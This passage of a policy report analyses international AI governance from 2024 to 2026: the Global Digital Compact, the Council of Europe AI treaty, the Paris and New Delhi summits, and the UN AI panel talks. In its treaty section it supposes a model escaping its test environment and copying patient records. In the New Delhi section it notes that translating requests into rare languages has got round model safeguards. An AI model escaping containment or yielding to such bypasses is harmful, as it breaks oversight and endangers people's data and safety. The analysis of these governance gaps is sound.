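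A joint working group of UN bodies handles implementation, and ODET, the ITU and UNESCO lead its work on the AI objective, according to the United Nations' *GDC Implementation*. By October 2026, ODET had counted 2,426 initiatives in its online portal for digital cooperation, which indicates activity but not results. In June 2026, the office's website also listed a UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network, although governments had left such a network out of the Compact.

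The United Nations' *GDC Implementation Map* (2025) estimates that governments and other stakeholders lead about 80 per cent of the Compact's commitments. Yet the detailed part of the map lists UN initiatives, and the UN designed its public progress tracker for tasks assigned to UN bodies. In November 2025, the tracker's menu on the United Nations' *About the Pact* had only two entries for the AI objective, capacity-building and financing. It had no entry for human oversight, which is up to governments.

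The two AI entries track what the UN has organised and published. The United Nations' *Objective 5.7* sets nine milestones for capacity-building, five of which are conferences. The most measurable is training 10,000 people by the end of 2025. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, on financing, has one milestone, submitting the Secretary-General's report. It is marked as completed, although submitting the report does not itself provide any funding.

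At a UN consultation in April 2026 on a plan to coordinate the Compact with the WSIS process, one speaker asked for measurable outcomes and more detailed timelines, according to a record published by UNGIS, a group of UN agencies that work on digital issues.

Soft law can also gain strength when governments repeat it, but the South Centre reports that within months of adopting the Compact, governments were reluctant to reuse its wording in other UN resolutions, including one on digital technology for development. Some governments that joined the consensus on the Compact apparently did not want its language to become standard.

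### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The financing report requested in paragraph 63, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), came out in July 2025. In it, the Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, at least ten times the sum in the Compact's first draft. All contributions would be voluntary.

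The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). The fund would concentrate on the lowest tier, where private investors see little prospect of a return. Over two to four years, it would help a group of these countries acquire basic computing power, data, skills and access to existing models, along with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

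Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, but the report also suggests newer sources. Technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion, they would need to apply the higher rate to $2 trillion of transactions, or the lower rate to $10 trillion. Donor countries could make money available sooner by backing bonds with long-term pledges, as they have done for vaccines. Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if the country invested the same amount in AI capacity.

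These ideas have worked in other fields, but under different conditions. The vaccine bonds depend on legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The report models the platforms' contribution on an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but stresses that the contribution would be a donation, not a tax. A platform could therefore stop paying at any time.

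The Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023, had received commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, less than a hundredth of the proposed Global Fund's minimum. The commitments came from nine governments and three philanthropic funders, but not from the United States, China or any AI developer. The money has to cover digital public infrastructure, open-source software and work with cities as well as AI. On AI, it helped to keep experts and governments engaged until the Assembly created the panel and dialogue.

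Even with full funding, the Global Fund would do little directly to make advanced AI safer, because it would support the countries furthest from building such systems. Its indirect value could be greater. The Secretary-General argues that basic technical capacity would let these countries participate meaningfully in discussions of AI rules.

### How the Compact answers the coverage questions

| Question | Answer | Basis |
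|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Partly: AI in general, including before release, but not military AI | Paragraphs 4 and 8(i) |
| **Risks named** | No severe risk by name; only risks "not yet fully known" | Paragraph 3 |
| **Who is obliged** | Governments, politically; a call on developers | Paragraphs 25, 32, 36 and 55 |
| **What they must do** | Set up the panel and dialogue; otherwise general promises on AI safety and oversight, without threshold or date | Paragraphs 55 to 57 |
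| **Who checks** | The UN tracks its own tasks, and governments will review the Compact in 2027; nobody checks developers | Paragraphs 71 and 74 |

These answers resemble those for the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021, which is more detailed on testing and impact assessment. The Compact's advantage is that governments used it to create new institutions. Its commitments on the panel and dialogue were specific enough to verify, and governments kept them in August 2025.

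## September 2024 to February 2026: a binding treaty and two summits

Governments began signing the first binding international treaty on AI seventeen days before the General Assembly adopted the Compact. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Two years later it had 21 signatures but one ratification, so it did not yet bind anyone. Over the same period, the AI summits that began at Bletchley moved on to Paris and New Delhi, where governments wrote much less about severe risks.

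### Who negotiated the treaty and who has joined

A committee of the Council of Europe negotiated the treaty between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the EU and eleven states from outside the Council as participants, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China did not take part. The report also records 68 observers from civil society and industry, but from early 2023 governments drafted the text in a smaller group that excluded them.

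Ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, and signing began in Vilnius on 5 September. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's list of parties (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) showed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine.

Only the EU had ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

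The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification would count only towards the five. No EU country had signed separately, so unless one does, the three will have to come from signatories such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so even if four governments had ratified at the end of October 2026, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

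The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification would normally need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

### The choice governments have over companies

Article 3 of the treaty treats public bodies and companies differently (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must apply the treaty to AI activities of public authorities and of companies acting on their behalf. It therefore covers a model that a welfare office uses to assess claims, regardless of who built it.

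For all other private activity, governments must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. They can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Each government declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

According to the explanatory report, these other measures need not include new laws and may be voluntary. A government could therefore point to company promises like those made in Seoul and argue that it complies with the treaty. The report is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The negotiators also expected governments that chose this option to change their approach as their own regulation developed.

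By October 2026, Overheid.nl listed three declarations on how the treaty would apply to companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other measures. The United States had not declared a choice. Its decision would affect the treaty's coverage of advanced AI more than any other, because most of the leading developers are based there.

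The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the AI policy campaign group CAIDP, called this a potentially significant loophole. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treatment of public and private actors to the setting of the negotiations. Treating them differently probably made it easier for governments with little AI regulation to sign. But if those governments all choose voluntary measures, the treaty will add little for companies that do not work for the state.

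Federal states may also reserve the right to apply the treaty in line with the division of powers between central and regional government. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the treaty would bind the federal government, but on matters reserved to states such as California, it would only have to pass the treaty's provisions on to them and encourage them to act.

### National security and unreleased models

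The treaty doesn't cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whether an agency or a company carries them out, but these activities must still comply with international human rights law.

This exclusion plainly includes intelligence agencies, so it is wider than the one in the Compact, which is limited to the "non-military domain". It is also clearer about general-purpose models. Under the explanatory report, the treaty still covers "dual use" systems insofar as they are intended for purposes other than national security. If a company sells the same model to the public and to an intelligence service, the treaty covers the public version, and the government can exempt the service's work. As with the Compact, though, each government decides what is excluded.

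The treaty's research exemption matters more for advanced AI. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills, and the model escapes the test environment and copies patient records from a hospital. Testing that can have this result has the potential to interfere with the right to privacy, so the exemption should not apply. The developer might respond that the environment had seemed secure and nobody could have foreseen the breach. The treaty does not specify how likely the interference must be for the exemption not to apply.

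A second developer might use written questions in a closed laboratory to test whether its model can help design a pathogen. Such a test does not threaten anyone's rights, so the exemption would probably apply, even though someone who stole the model could do great harm with it.

It is less clear whether the treaty covers internal use. A company whose engineers use a model every day has arguably made it available for use, but the company could also describe their work as research. The treaty does not define "available for use". According to the explanatory report, once systems become available, they should in principle comply with the treaty "including in regard to their design and development". A regulator could therefore review how the company built the model, but only after the period of internal use had ended.

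One duty does apply during research. Under Article 25, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" on significant effects of AI, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. No earlier AI text comes closer to a binding duty to share information about incidents. The Article 25 duty is still much weaker than the duty to report nuclear accidents, since it has no defined trigger or deadline and does not require companies to inform their governments.

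### Managing risks and reporting on it

Article 16, the treaty's risk-management duty, requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for the severity and likelihood of harm, apply repeatedly over a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require testing before first use and after significant changes.

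These steps resemble those in company safety frameworks, but the treaty sets no capability threshold and does not require anyone to stop developing a model. Governments must consider whether to ban or suspend "certain uses" of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because this provision covers uses, it gives little support for a halt to training.

The treaty doesn't name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A government could still cover them under the right to life, and the requirement to weigh severity would then favour strict measures. But the examples in the explanatory report are mostly about discrimination, surveillance and elections. The negotiators knew about the severe risks, since they listed the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code among the texts they had considered, but they kept to the Council of Europe's usual subjects.

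Each party must set up or designate an independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Parties must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of their own representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Their reports must cover what they have done about both public authorities and companies.

The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but it has no power to inspect a developer or penalise a government. If two parties disagree, they negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice. In practice, enforcement would depend on the national oversight bodies, whose strength would vary from country to country.

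### Paris: the AI Action Summit

The third AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, co-chaired by France and India. Around 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, Japan, Canada and the EU, joined its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to join.

The statement covers wider access to AI, market concentration, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. Signatories also called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". They praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, took note of the voluntary commitments from those summits, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

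The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American government gave no comparably detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

The Paris summit did not produce the risk thresholds that governments had planned in Seoul. France announced €109 billion in private AI investment there. Chesterman writes that the summit abandoned "AI Safety" in favour of "AI Action", and that many attendees found it closer to a trade show promoting AI than a forum on managing it.

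### New Delhi: the AI Impact Summit

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the global South, in February 2026. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration.

The declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The countries include the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia. The total soon rose to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration was the first from these summits since Bletchley that both the United States and China had joined.

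The declaration has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under most of them, governments "take note of" a voluntary project, such as a collection of successful AI applications that other countries can copy, or a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The text does not commit any government to provide money, pass a law or meet a deadline.

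The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They add that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration does not name any danger, though a generous reader could take "security aspects" to include cyberattacks or even loss of control.

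The wording on severe risk became weaker from summit to summit. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris signatories singled out information integrity, and the New Delhi text mentioned only unspecified "security aspects". This shift also departs from the wider pattern Natorski found, in which international texts on AI usually present its opportunities alongside its risks.

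Governments had settled most of the wording before they arrived at the summit. A draft dated 10 February, which the Council of the European Union circulated to EU delegations as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. That draft was already marked "revised", so governments may have discussed severe risks in an earlier one.

### Two new company commitments

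AI companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants. Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen also took part.

IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes the two commitments. Companies will share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They will also strengthen testing of their models in different languages and cultural settings.

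In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment on languages clear but non-binding, and credit it to years of research and advocacy. The commitment could also help with safety, because testing in more languages could expose gaps in a model's safeguards. Researchers have sometimes got round these safeguards by translating a dangerous request into a language that was rare in the model's training data. But neither commitment deals with severe risks directly or includes anything like the Seoul promise to stop if a model is too dangerous. The companies made different promises in New Delhi without formally withdrawing the ones they had made in Seoul.

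### A retreat from safety or a correction

Commercial and geopolitical pressure may explain the change. Governments were competing for AI investment, and the hosts in Paris and New Delhi both had large sums to announce. The American position also changed when a new administration took office in January 2025. The United States stayed out of the Paris statement, which had one short passage on safety, and joined the New Delhi declaration, which had none. A host that wanted American support therefore had a reason to leave safety out.

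Britain's conduct also fits this explanation. It refused to join in Paris partly because the text was too weak on national security, then a year later endorsed a declaration that covered the subject even less. Britain may have had other reasons for joining, such as its relations with India, but the security content cannot have persuaded it.

The other explanation is that the early summits' agenda was too narrow because most countries had no part in them. Many of those left out worry more about being unable to afford AI or having models that do not work in their languages than about what the most capable model might do. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the New Delhi summit as a move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI.

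A commentator quoted in The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons* made a more political version of this argument. He said that India and the global South use the idea of a "commons" to argue against leaving AI capabilities, data, standards and safety norms as "private infrastructure controlled by a few companies". On this view, who controls advanced AI is itself a question of risk, and the earlier summits were badly placed to address it because a few rich countries and companies had most of the influence there.

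The argument that the new agenda was a correction explains well why access, languages and jobs were added, but not why severe risks had to be dropped, since a declaration can cover both. Brazil, India and Kenya had all accepted the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so the concern was not limited to rich countries. The new agenda also gave poorer countries few commitments they could hold anyone to. If their priorities had driven the text, it would probably have included at least some promise of money or computing power.

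Pressure is therefore the better explanation for what the summits dropped, but the evidence is circumstantial because governments did not publish the earlier drafts or their comments on them. Some of the work on severe risks also continued in the network of AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report, so a host might reasonably have thought that a summit of leaders did not need to repeat it.

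### How these texts answer the coverage questions

| | Council of Europe convention (2024) | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law; most research before release is exempt, as is defence | AI in general | AI in general |
| **Risks named** | Harm to rights and democracy, but no severe risk by name | Information integrity, but no severe risk by name | None; only "potential security aspects" |
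| **Who is obliged** | States that ratify, legally, once it is in force; companies only through them | Governments, politically | Governments, politically |
| **What they must do** | Manage risks, set up oversight and report within two years; no capability threshold | Cooperate on shared priorities | Nothing specific |
| **Who checks** | National oversight bodies; other parties read the reports | Nobody | Nobody |

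The New Delhi company commitments would add developers to the third row, voluntarily, but not for any severe risk.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, immediately before or after the ITU's yearly AI for Good summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

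The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of preparations. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

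Safety is back among the official priorities, but the wording refers to the use of AI, which may not include how developers train and test their models. Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, also wants the summit to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". That could help, because each host so far has chosen a new agenda and no permanent body has followed up on the previous one.

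## 2025: negotiating the UN panel, the dialogue and the WSIS review

The Global Digital Compact committed governments to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but left the membership, duties and funding of both to later talks. Costa Rica and Spain led those talks from January 2025, and on 26 August the UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. In December the Assembly also completed WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, with a resolution that mostly left AI to the panel and the dialogue.

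### From the elements paper to the adopted text

Maritza Chan and Héctor Gómez, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, chaired the first consultation on 17 January, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025) by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The timetable in the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* shows one consultation with stakeholders in February and a briefing for them in April. Governments had eight readings of the drafts in April and May alone.

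The co-facilitators first collected governments' ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. It contained the most ambitious plans for the panel, under which experts would assess AI systems' capabilities and risks, forecast the technology's direction, and give "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The adopted text kept only the assessment of risks. Negotiators had previously dropped early warnings from the first draft of the Compact.

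Five drafts followed. The table compares them on three points that changed repeatedly.

| Text | Who chooses the panel | What governments would produce on AI governance | UN support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elements paper** (28 February) | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | Non-binding outputs | A secretariat within the UN |
| **Zero draft** (19 March) | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Nothing beyond a summary by the co-chairs | ODET, ITU and UNESCO |
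| **Rev. 1** (15 May) | A 20-member appointment committee | A declaration, adopted by the Assembly | ODET, ITU and UNESCO |
| **Rev. 2** (4 June) | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's "closed list" | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact | No body named |
| **Rev. 3** (24 June) | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A separate resolution before the review | UN-wide, including an inter-agency group on AI |
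| **Rev. 4** (17 July) | As in rev. 3 | A negotiated declaration | As in rev. 3 |
| **Adopted text** (26 August) | As in rev. 3 | "Common understandings" | As in rev. 3 |

### What the panel and the dialogue can do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN AI Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they publish one summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with thematic briefs when they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may report that a safeguard often fails but not recommend that governments require a better one. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

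The panel works by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It has no power to test a model or ask a company for its records, which limits what it can learn about unreleased systems. If a developer's own tests showed that an unreleased model could break into a power grid's control systems, and the company kept the result private, the panel would have no research to analyse. An employee could tell the panel, which may consult outside experts informally, but neither the company nor its government has to.

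The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN meeting and alternately in Geneva and New York. Governments and stakeholders sit in the same plenary, which includes a segment for ministers and other senior officials. The resolution gives the dialogue two aims, helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides, and lists seven themes. Two relate closely to advanced AI: the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and their transparency, accountability and human oversight. Another theme, added in rev. 3, is the development of open AI models, with no condition about safety.

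For each meeting, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write their own summary of the meeting. Severe risks will therefore get time on the agenda only if the co-chairs want to discuss them. Like the Compact, the resolution covers only the non-military domain.

Member states formally launched the dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, and the call for panel candidates ran until 31 October, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations.

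### How a declaration became "common understandings"

Governments disagreed for months about whether the dialogue should lead to a text agreed by governments. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the first revision had the co-chairs consult on a declaration whenever the dialogue met in New York, and the Assembly would adopt it. The second revision replaced this with a "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the 2027 review of the Compact. The third revision, which the UN published as *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), called for a separate resolution on AI governance before that review. CADE reports that this was contentious.

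Rev. 4, the United Nations draft of 17 July, took a middle course. It proposed that the diplomats in charge of the Compact's review "hold intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Companies and other stakeholders could then endorse the declaration.

Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second dialogue will instead "hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" on those priority areas. That dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

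The main loss is the declaration, a text that governments negotiate line by line and can later quote to one another. "Common understandings" could take that form, but they could also be a short list attached to a summary, and the resolution does not require anyone to adopt them. "Consultations" is also a looser word than "negotiations", because co-chairs can consult governments one at a time and then report where they seem to agree. Developers lost the chance to endorse the result, so the UN gave up a possible way to get them to put their names to shared priorities, as some had done in Seoul.

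Governments kept much of rev. 4 despite changing the wording. They must still seek agreement on the same subject, and the result still feeds into the 2027 review and "further discussions". The resolution does not prevent them from turning it into a declaration later. The co-chairs must now take stakeholders' contributions into account, whereas rev. 4 mentioned only the summaries of earlier dialogues.

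A declaration would have been soft law, and it might have been as vague as the New Delhi declaration. It would still have been useful for making disagreements visible. Any governments that wanted to keep loss of control off the list of priorities would have had to object to a specific line in a draft. In consultations, the co-chairs can leave out a subject if they don't expect agreement on it.

Some groups had reasons to prefer the weaker version. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) urged governments to keep the dialogue away from "purely state negotiated outcomes". The group feared that other participants would be pushed aside once diplomats had a text to negotiate.

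### The dispute over governments' influence

Tony Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 in UN negotiations on AI, described the main dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026). He wrote that developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could give it administrative and governance guidance. Countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke worked for one side, but the drafts are consistent with his account.

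Rev. 1 came closest to what the Group of 77 wanted. It proposed a Plenary on AI, a new body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. The committee that appointed the panel would have twenty members, ten elected by the plenary from government nominees and ten appointed by the Secretary-General.

Rev. 2 removed both the plenary and the committee. Global Partners Digital reported that by mid-June the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support the draft. They wanted the new institutions to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and they stressed the primacy of governments.

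The final text gives governments influence over who sits on the panel but little over what it writes. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to their nominations, balance the membership by region and gender, and take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China cannot dominate the panel by numbers. The General Assembly then appoints the members and can comment on the panel's work when the co-chairs report, but it has no right to change a draft.

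### Civil society's part in choosing members

Civil society groups also objected to the zero draft, for almost the opposite reason. Their joint letter of 4 April, which the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 published as *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), called for strong safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance". They preferred rev. 1's appointment committee, and Global Partners Digital called its removal part of "a clear regression". Like the Group of 77, these organisations disliked rev. 2, but they wanted governments to have a weaker role, while the Group of 77 wanted a stronger one.

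Civil society got little of what it wanted. The second and third revisions of the UN draft required the Secretary-General to consider nominations from governments "and other nominations". The fourth revision mentioned neither, and the adopted text restored only governments' nominations. Scientists could still put themselves forward through the open call, whose criteria the UN had to publish, but no organisation outside the UN and its member states had a formal part in choosing among them.

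### Independence from technology companies

Governments mostly agreed on conflicts of interest. Oweke explains that companies fund much AI research, which favours work with commercial uses over work on the technology's effects on society. Rev. 2 of the draft encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and rev. 3 required them to. The final text requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term, as civil society had asked in the letter that ARTICLE 19 published.

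Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The resolution does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures, and it sets no rule for when a member must stay out of a discussion. It bars UN employees from the panel but allows employees of AI companies, including up to two from the same company. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative had proposed a stricter rule in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, under which the leading experts would have no direct ties to industry or government. This would have made the panel more independent but less well informed about advanced AI. The companies that build these systems hold much of the practical knowledge of how they behave before release, and a panel that cannot demand documents has few other ways to get it. Four members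 out of 40 seems a tolerable compromise, provided the others can see when a colleague is assessing an employer's products.

### UN agencies and money

Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN bodies with overlapping work on AI compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments for wording that strengthens their own mandates. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the zero draft gave the support work to ODET (the UN's digital office), the ITU and UNESCO. Rev. 2 removed all three names. The adopted text refers instead to the capacities of the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which involves many UN bodies.

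The deletion had a limited effect. Negotiators had removed the ITU, ODET and UNESCO from the text, but the three bodies still helped to choose the panel. When the Assembly appointed the first members, Secretary-General António Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

The Secretary-General must provide support "within existing resources and mandates", so the resolution creates two institutions without adding to the UN's budget for them. It encourages governments, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions, for example to pay for travel by delegates from poorer countries. Donors' contributions must be public, a condition added in rev. 3. An AI developer could therefore contribute any amount to the panel that assesses the risks of its products, as long as the contribution was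 public. The elements paper also provided for the panel's publications to appear in all six official UN languages, but the resolution does not, perhaps because translation is expensive.

### How the design differs from the climate panel

Supporters often compare the UN AI Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Oweke places the two in the same tradition but finds three important differences.

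| | IPCC | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Government approval** | Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers | Governments appoint the members and hear updates, but do not approve reports |
| **Length of cycle** | Six to seven years | One year |
| **Rules of procedure** | A plenary of all member governments decides them | The resolution names no one to decide them |

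A minister cannot easily dismiss a summary that the ministry's own officials have approved. But officials can also weaken or delay a finding, and Oweke notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel avoids this problem, but governments can more easily ignore its reports when they dislike them.

An annual cycle suits AI because the technology changes quickly. A six-year assessment begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would not be complete until late 2028, when most of the systems in its early chapters would be out of use. But the IPCC spends much of its cycle reviewing drafts, and a panel that must report every year has far less time for that. Oweke adds that the thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the main report.

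The lack of rules of procedure could cause the most trouble. Such rules normally settle who reviews a draft, how members resolve disagreements and how they handle conflicts of interest. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". If panel members now write the rules themselves, they gain independence, but a government that objects to a finding could also attack the procedure behind it, which governments never approved.

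### The WSIS review breaks its silence twice

The second negotiation of 2025, on WSIS+20, overlapped with the first. The UN ambassadors of Kenya and Albania, Ekitela Lokaale and Suela Janina, became co-facilitators in April and published a zero draft on 29 August, three days after the Assembly adopted the AI resolution. According to Afnic, which runs the .fr domain, the talks ended much as the Compact's had. Governments broke the silence procedure on the third revision, reopening several dozen paragraphs, and a compromise fourth version failed a few days before the deadline. The President of the General Assembly then intervened, and the Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 by consensus on 17 December.

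Financing was one obstacle. According to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), members of the Group of 77 wanted new ways to finance digital infrastructure and training, the United States opposed any new mechanism, and the EU preferred to coordinate existing ones better. They compromised on an ITU-led task force that will work within existing resources and report in 2027 on funding gaps.

On AI, the Group of 77 sought stronger commitments to training and technology transfer. The EU and others wanted the WSIS texts to stay technology-neutral and to leave AI governance to the process the Compact had started. The EU's approach largely prevailed.

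### What the WSIS review says about AI

Only four of the 127 paragraphs in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) are mainly about AI. In the first, governments "note" the Compact's approaches to AI governance. In the second, they encourage partnerships on training, computing power and open models. In the third, which is the most specific, they ask the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's existing AI training, fill gaps, set up a fellowship for government officials and report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026. These tasks fall to UN staff, not to governments or companies. In the fourth, governments note the work to set up the panel and welcome the dialogue.

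Paragraphs on jobs and on the energy and water that data centres use also mention AI briefly. Another paragraph counts open AI models among digital public goods if they respect privacy, international law and best practice, but omits the Compact's condition that they be "safe and secure".

The section on AI does not promise stronger safeguards, although UN News' *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards* (2025) reported that governments had promised them. The closest text is paragraph 70, on human rights, where governments commit to "appropriate safeguards" against harm from the use of digital and emerging technologies in general. That paragraph closely follows one in the Compact, so it hardly strengthens existing commitments.

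In paragraph 13, governments also repeat, almost word for word, the Compact's line on new risks that are "not yet fully known", and recognise a need to ensure human oversight of technology. For advanced AI, these are the most useful lines in the document, because they make it somewhat harder to treat the Compact's wording as a one-off. But the paragraph's list of stages in the life of a technology covers only design, development, deployment and use, and leaves out testing, which the Compact includes. Paragraph 71, where governments call on companies to respect human rights, has a longer list that starts with conception and includes evaluation.

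### A permanent forum and a link to the Compact

The review's clearest decision, in paragraph 99, was to make the Internet Governance Forum, the discussion body that governments created in Tunis, a permanent UN forum. The forum's mandate had previously needed periodic renewal, most recently for ten years in 2015. The same paragraph provides for a secretariat in the UN's economic and social department and "appropriate staffing and resources". Governments also asked the Secretary-General for a proposal on sustainable funding by September 2026.

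The Forum still makes no binding decisions. Some governments wanted part of its meetings reserved for themselves, but others worried that this would undermine its multi-stakeholder character. In the end, governments called on the Forum to work on a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Global Partners Digital points out that nobody yet knows how this will operate.

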